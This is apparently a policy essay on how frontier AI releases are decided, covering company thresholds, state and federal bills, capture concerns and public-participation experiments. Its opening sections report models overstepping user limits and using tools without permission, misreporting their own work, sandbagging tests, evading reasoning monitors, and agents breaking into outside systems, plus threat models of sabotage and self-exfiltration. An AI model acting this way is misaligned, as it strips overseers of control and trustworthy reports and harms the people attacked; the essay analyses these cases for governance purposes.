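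### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

A developer can also decide that a model isn't ready for any customer. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model handled complex tasks better than its predecessor but was worse at staying within the limits users set. In some tests it continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

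Some of this may have happened because OpenAI had reduced what it calls model laziness, in which a model stops before finishing a difficult task. A more persistent model that finds a file it needs is locked may look for another way in when it should have asked. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reports Jain's view that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

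The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons, even in a competitive market. However, the bar, as the head of safety describes it, leaves a lot to the judgment of the people applying it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about 6.1. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use it the same day. The rollout was much faster than GPT-6 Astra's, although OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity.

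OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. The table gives the main differences from GPT-6 Astra, based on the passages that thezvi quotes and discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Subject | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most tests of whether it acts as intended | Similar results |
| Reports on its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
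| Awareness of being in a test | More signs of it |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Better at evading it in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, after which OpenAI changed which requests it refuses |
| Ability to help improve AI | The first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High threshold |
| Versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests | Only for customers with separate approval for Daybreak Red |

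OpenAI had held back 6.1 partly because it gave poor accounts of its work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of describing its work. The fault may have been less serious this time, but comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra cannot show how much OpenAI had improved on 6.1.

Changes to the controls around the model are easier to see. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthened containment during internal training and evaluation. It resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg (2026).

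More monitoring helps less if the model is better at evading it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, after testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said auditors need methods that don't rely solely on a model's written reasoning. thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, but he accepts that, for now, monitors that follow both reasoning and actions can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

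### Who gets early access

Large firms have an advantage when a company decides whom to trust. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* lists Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Cisco and CrowdStrike among Daybreak's partners. Applicants to the programme must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. A firm with its own lawyers will probably find this easier than a volunteer who maintains free software. Partners can also build OpenAI's cyber models into the products they sell, so early access may help them commercially.

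Defenders can be exposed if they lack access to frontier models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people responding to the attack could not use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. He says in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that Daybreak Blue fixes that gap.

Some security researchers still find Daybreak Blue too restrictive, arguing that attackers can use open-weights models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reported. OpenAI's own tests lend their complaint some support. On a set of sensitive cybersecurity requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for general users and 2% for members of Daybreak Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red completed 95%. But the requests were for tasks such as building a chain of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security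 Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, and a defender who reviews code may seldom need help with those.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports structured access as a way to let more academic researchers study commercial models, but warns that it could entrench inequalities between institutions. It recommends a standard procedure for granting access, possibly through the NAIRR, an American programme that provides researchers with computing resources.

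OpenAI answers that it wants to get its models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers use AI on a large scale. It says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which OpenAI reported and Firefox's developers repaired, so people who use Firefox are safer even if they don't have access to the model. OpenAI also spent $1.2 million on searching for flaws in Linux, the free operating system, and the search covered 948 potential problems. This is a strong reply on safety, but it doesn't address the commercial advantage.

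### Who sets and judges the thresholds

A company that judges its own model against its own threshold has an incentive to judge leniently. OpenAI points out that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached these levels of capability. It also disclosed Astra's possible Critical rating in August, though a company concerned only with sales might have kept quiet.

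Developers also invite outsiders to test their models, and the outsiders' results don't always match the developers' own. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found slightly lower scores on High-level biology tasks than for GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint. Both findings could be correct because the tests were different, but the company decides how much weight to give each.

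Testers also depend on the company for access, and may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Shevlane argues that structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because they could let someone else decide who gets access, or governments could regulate them. With Astra, OpenAI ran the programme that determined who got access first.

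A company can also change its stages whenever it likes. OpenAI made subscribers wait for GPT-6 Astra, but eleven weeks later it gave them a more capable model the day it was released. Mynavi News noted that, in the meantime, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Companies have also weakened some of their written commitments.

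Developers can reply that a company should change its plans as it learns. By November, OpenAI had more than two months of experience with a similar model, which could justify a shorter wait. But outsiders would struggle to tell a decision based on this experience from one based on a rival's launch.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

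He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had run the tests it described and kept to its own thresholds, which would make it harder for the company to relax a rule quietly before a launch. But a company that launched against the auditor's advice would face no legal penalty under the accord.

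## The case for government review before release

Supporters of government review think a voluntary accord is not enough, and that a public authority should examine the most dangerous models before release and be able to act on what it finds. Some want full licensing, while others would settle for the right to test a model or delay its release for a few weeks.

### The argument for review

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a detailed case for government review before release. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily all endorse every claim. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked a Senate subcommittee for a safety review before any widespread release and for an agency that could recall a product afterwards. He thought someone other than the company should look at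 a product before it was introduced to 100 million people.

Competition for customers does little to protect people who never use an AI model. The main danger from a car or a toy is to the people who use it, and buyers can choose a safer brand. But customers may be happy with an AI model that is dangerous only to others.

AI companies judge the products they sell. OpenAI, for example, measured Astra against a threshold it had written itself. Outsiders would struggle to do this job because nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She concludes that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading AI developers should let third parties audit and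 attack their models.

Releasing an AI model can cause harm that nobody can undo. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Keeping weights secret only slows the spread of a capability. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years.

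**Courts that act too late.** A fine or a lawsuit follows the harm, whereas a licence is meant to prevent it.

None of these premises is enough alone. Factories also harm people who aren't their customers, and governments often deal with that through taxes and fines. A private auditor could check a seller's claims without government involvement. The case for review is strongest where all four premises hold, which is true of few AI products. Nearly all of them fail to hold for a chatbot that gives bad recipes, while all four probably hold for a model that can break into well-defended computers, especially if its weights leak.

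Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only for the highest-risk activities, and only if other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that rules made too early could become fixed while the technology changed, and that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies it was supposed to control. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra weakens the concern that licensing might be excessive, but not the other two.

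In 2026, several writers called for a permanent agency because the government had begun to intervene without one. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that officials had no trusted way to check the security claim and no milder remedy if it was true. He proposes an AI security review agency, set up by statute, with emergency powers designed for the purpose. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency with a wider remit that covers competition and data protection as well as safety testing. They compare using old laws for new purposes to the quick fixes that make software harder to maintain.

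### Five powers over a release

"Government review" can mean anything from receiving a report to banning a product. Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The state might have any of five powers:

- **To be notified.** The company tells officials what the model can do. They can warn hospitals and banks, but they can't change the release.
- **To test.** Officials examine the model themselves and may find something the company missed.
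- **To attach conditions.** Officials can require better safeguards, or restrict the model to vetted customers.
- **To delay.** Officials can hold the model back for a fixed time, perhaps while software makers repair the flaws it has found.
- **To refuse.** The company may not release the model unless officials are satisfied.

If a company needs a licence to release a model, it has to wait for a decision, so a slow or understaffed agency delays every release. If officials only have the power to delay a release, a slow agency lets every model through, because releases go ahead unless officials act in time.

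### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, and all three laws are relatively mild. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law also requires companies to report serious incidents and protects employees who disclose safety concerns.

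New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 goes a little further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of a developer's safeguards, starting in 2028.

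The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law omits the prohibition. Even under the earlier version, the developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, rather than applying for a licence, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the developer got it wrong.

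An article in Just Security points out that the California and New York laws do not let regulators halt a deployment or require a company to reduce a risk. A company can therefore release a model that officials consider dangerous and still comply fully, as long as it has described the danger accurately.

### Federal bills

Congress has considered stronger powers but has not enacted them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. Companies that violated this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require a system to pass the tests before release.

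Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish a safety plan, hire licensed auditors every six months, and disclose their risk assessments before each release. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people, so the draft would cover much smaller disasters.

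In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Lawyers call this preemption, and it has divided Congress more than the safety rules have.

Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would license the organisations that audit models, but not the models themselves, and the government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies close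 gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would give officials that power and let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic has its own draft bill, which would let the government block a release under narrow conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

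The table places these laws and proposals on the scale, along with two others.

| Law or proposal | Power over a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Be notified | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Be notified | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Be notified, with yearly outside audits | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Be notified, with outside audits every six months | Draft, since split up |
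| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Be notified, with outside audits and emergency powers | In a House committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Test | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| National AI Charter Act | Test high-risk systems in government facilities | Outline only |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan would revise it | Attach conditions | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Delay or refuse, through a judge | Private draft |
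| AI Kill Switch Act | None before release, but can order a shutdown afterwards | In a House committee |

### Prospects in the new Congress

Any federal bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. That schedule now looks unlikely because the bill's two main sponsors disagree about the text.

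Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would have to win over four Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could win that many, since Hawley and several other Republican senators already want to act. A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump opposes binding rules for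 AI, and in March the White House asked Congress not to create a new regulator, according to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026).

Wiblin wants much stronger regulation, but he expects progress mainly on measures that both parties already like, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Congress could also put money for government testing into the annual defence bill, which is hard to veto. Federal law may therefore soon grant the first two powers on the scale. Before it grants a power to refuse a release, the president would probably have to change position, or an incident would have to be serious enough to change the minds of many Republicans.

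Even the milder measures could fail despite public support. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that several AI bills with support from both parties failed the last time Democrats controlled the Senate.

### Capture by industry or politicians

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. AI companies already have considerable influence over the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, the journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy such state laws into federal law and preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that helped write a rule can usually comply with it more easily than a newcomer. A September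 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warns of such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

Politicians could misuse a review too. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that blind trust in the state would leave frontier AI with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees." In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to limit how the military used its models. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic came three months later, and some people saw it as retaliation.

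Rasser replies that this is what happens without an agency. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the Commerce Department acted within about a day. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Rasser considers a system already captured if one company's unverified claim can decide a public matter. A statutory agency would have to follow the same procedure for every developer.

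To make regulatory capture harder, Anderljung and colleagues suggest a waiting period before officials may take jobs with companies they have regulated, regular rotation of staff, and including a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking. Anthropic's draft protects companies from a vindictive official by leaving the decision to a judge.

These replies are more convincing about politicians than about industry. A fixed procedure and a judge make it harder to punish a company for its politics. They do less about the shortage of independent experts. An agency that relies on companies to explain their own models can follow its procedure and still be captured by the industry. Outside auditors have a similar problem if the companies choose and pay them.

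### Loss of ground to China

Opponents also fear that review would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) writes that President Trump cancelled an order that made frontier developers share safety test results with the government. Trump thought the requirement could slow innovation and cause the United States to lose its lead.

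Delaying a release need not delay research, because the company can use the model internally and train the next one while officials examine it. The company does lose revenue and whatever it would have learned from customers, and these losses could be large if the review took many months. A review of a few weeks is unlikely to decide which country leads in AI, particularly as China has its own checks on public chatbots.

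The lead also depends on chips and security. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, which Just Security describes as the part of the supply chain that governments control most firmly. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If so, a review that made companies improve their security would help preserve the lead. The objection is stronger against a review of training, since that could slow research.

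### Open weights from abroad

An American agency could refuse to approve a model from OpenAI, but it couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights of a similar one. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, said in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models." The agency could forbid American companies to host or sell the foreign model, though criminals could still download it elsewhere.

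Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if the model made harm significantly more likely than it already was. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, reviewers therefore have little reason to block an American one, and defenders may need it.

Like the head start from Anthropic's limited preview, refusing to allow a release is useful only until others have a comparable model. If that takes only three weeks, the review may not be worthwhile. Officials would need to estimate how long it would take for each dangerous capability, and it is likely to take longer if the model is expensive to train and well protected against theft.

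### Harm before release

Another objection is that a review at release comes too late, because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it. This happened several times in 2026. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. By late August, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI law.

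METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already explained why this could happen. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three risks that begin before release:

- **Theft.** Someone may steal the weights as soon as they exist. Testing the model before release does little about this.
- **Misuse by insiders.** A few employees could use a very capable model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons.
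- **Unintended goals.** An AI agent could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, possibly even during training.

METR still considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient. It adds that training is in one respect harder to reverse than release, because a company can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing a hosted model, but somebody may steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

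Groups with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published in October by the liberal Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, calls undisclosed models a loophole in the voluntary government testing that Executive Order 14409 provides for. It says the most capable models are available only to the companies' own staff.

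A strict review at release could give companies more reason to keep their best models to themselves, if they need a licence to release a model but not to use it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may want to reach artificial general intelligence first while releasing less to the public, and that the chance to regulate internal deployment may soon pass.

A bill can fail to cover the kind of incident lawmakers have in mind. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted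 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

### Review of training and internal deployment

The simplest way to extend review is to require earlier reports. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Scaling Securely*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, notes that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, and recommends one reporting standard that would satisfy California, New York and the European Union. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

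Officials can learn about a danger from reports, but they need other powers to control it. To give them some control, Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for development as well as one for deployment. Before a large training run, the developer would have to assess the risks and show that it could protect the weights from theft. The United States already regulates some dangerous research in this way. Most people who possess certain pathogens and toxins have to register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections, even if they sell nothing.

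For AI, the state could use any of its five powers at four points:

| Point | What officials could require |
|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Secure storage for the weights and a forecast of what the model will be able to do |
| During training | Tests of partly trained copies, with a pause if a dangerous ability appears |
| Before wide internal use | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring of staff and AI agents |
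| Before release | Tests of the safeguards and a plan for who gets access |

Government review should probably begin before a model goes into widespread internal use. METR says companies should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before then, and OpenAI's policy already calls for a review when a model moves out of research. A legal requirement would let outsiders see the results. It would also interfere less with research than requiring a licence for every training run, and officials would find such licences hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper.

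A review before internal use would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the danger came from the test itself. Officials would also have to regulate how companies run their most hazardous tests, including whether the models can reach the internet. The National AI Charter Act, an outline by Representative Pramila Jayapal, would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities. Government laboratories are not automatically safer, so they would need to meet the same containment rules as the companies. Leicht writes that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's testing environments.

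## The case for giving the public a say

Officials and company staff may agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. For example, OpenAI and the draft federal law set very different thresholds for the worst harms, and no test of a model can show which threshold is right. Supporters of public input think the people who would live with the risk should help decide whether to take it.

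### Legitimacy and knowledge

The argument from legitimacy is that nobody should impose a serious risk on other people without giving them a say in the decision. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital and publish its patients' records. The patients may never have used the model, and they didn't elect anyone at the company that released it.

AI companies often say they are "democratising" AI when they mean that more people can use it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates this aim from three others: letting more people help build AI, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions. The aims can conflict, because the public might choose to restrict access if given a say. For example, relatively few researchers need an AI tool for discovering drugs, but others could use it to find new poisons. People might prefer to limit the tool to those researchers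 and share the medicines they develop.

Seger and colleagues consider a decision legitimate if people accept that the process was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the result. They also warn that competition may push AI companies into rash releases, and compare this to the cost-cutting at BP that contributed to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. The comparison supports outside checks in general, which a government inspector could provide. The case for involving the public in particular is stronger on questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable.

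In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as a signatory.

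The statement would require public consent even for a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes technology companies for proceeding without that consent. But the statement doesn't explain how to measure consent, or whether people in one country could give it on behalf of everyone else. It also concerns development, which starts long before a company decides on a release.

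One argument for public input is that affected people notice harms that engineers miss. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the people a harm affects most are well placed to recognise it, and that whether language is toxic or biased often depends on context. A blind person can quickly tell whether a chatbot works with a screen reader. Few laypeople could have predicted that Astra would chain together unknown flaws in a browser, but a hospital's computer manager would know which machines the hospital cannot repair within a month.

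The two arguments imply consulting different people. A company that wants legitimacy should consult a cross-section of everyone at risk. If it wants to learn about a particular harm, it should look for the people most exposed to that harm, because a random sample may contain very few of them.

### Forms of participation

People can take part in a decision in several ways, and most of these leave the final choice with someone else.

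| Form | Who takes part | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | A sample of people, who answer set questions | None, though a politician or company may fear ignoring the result |
| Comment period | Anyone who writes in | A chance to object. American agencies generally have to answer significant comments when they make rules, but a company has no such duty |
| Citizens' panel | A cross-section chosen by lot, who hear from experts | Usually advice, unless the organiser promises to follow it |
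| Seat on a board | One or more public representatives | A vote and access to confidential evidence, but the other members can outvote them |
| Referendum | Every eligible voter who wishes to vote | A final decision if the law makes the result binding, but usually only a yes or no |

Some communities have used the stronger forms of public input for other technologies. Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a citizens' board on gene research in the 1970s, and the Florida Keys held a referendum on genetically engineered mosquitoes.

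Seger and colleagues favour panels chosen by lot, because people who volunteer for a consultation seldom represent everyone else. They note that a company could delegate a decision to such a panel. They also mention proposals for review boards that would consider the release of high-risk models and include members from several kinds of organisation. Such a board could examine a particular model at a particular time, which would be hard to do with a poll or referendum.

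To give the public a say, AI companies have mostly tried online voting, surveys and panels. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's and Anthropic's efforts as initial steps, and proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an organisation has gone.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what the public would put in one. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The invitation, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

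Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

To choose among these, the researchers used software to sort the participants into groups that tended to vote alike. It found two. Each statement then received a score:

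score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A but only 30% of B support a statement. About 73% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.285. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, so a statement needed strong support in both groups.

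*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a large minority whose members vote alike, but it does little for a small minority scattered across both groups, such as people with a rare disability.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The public's model did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. It showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The researchers think this may be because the public's constitution emphasized accessibility more. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

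This is modest evidence for the argument from knowledge, since ordinary people asked for something that Anthropic's constitution did not specifically cover. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

The experiment concerned only how a model behaves. The researchers even excluded a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. For the same reason, they would presumably have excluded a demand for longer testing before release.

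Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the company adopted one principle from the exercise, that Claude 3 should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, but kept most of its own principles. The same document describes how Anthropic uses tests, gradual access and monitoring in its release decisions, and mentions no role for the public. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude, Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that the company later moved away from the 2023 constitution. Anthropic says publishing the new one lets people give useful feedback, but giving feedback is a much weaker form of participation than helping to write it.

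### OpenAI's grants and survey

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI limited the grants to model behaviour, though it recognised that the public could usefully oversee other matters, such as AI's economic impact.

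One team, Collective Dialogues, found that 85% of its participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to AI policy as new problems arise, though the clause does not specify who makes the updates. Rappler also reported that people who took part became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. OpenAI said it would draw on what the teams had learned to build a process for collecting public input and using it to shape its models.

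OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with roughly a third of the participants in the United States. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

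The participants and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. The agreement may therefore exaggerate how well the Model Spec itself matches public opinion.

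OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its staff made these choices without asking the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. The study affected only OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and nobody asked the participants whether a model was ready for release.

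### The Meta and Stanford forums

Meta has consulted more people than either company. Since 2022, it has held Community Forums, most of them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again.

| Forum | Participants | Result that Meta has reported |
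|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | 257 in five countries | Lessons for later forums |
| Bullying in the metaverse, 2022 | Over 6,000 in 32 countries | Helped lead to a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Helped shape "foundational choices" in product design |
| AI agents, 2024 | 887 in five countries | No specific product change |
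| AI agents, 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | No specific product change |

The 2023 forum took place over one weekend in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed 38 proposals about chatbots, including whether they should seem human and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people who did not take part. This helps separate the effect of the forum from the effect of anything else people heard about AI at the time.

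After the discussions, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% among Americans and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. People who want slower releases therefore can't assume that a better-informed public will agree with them.

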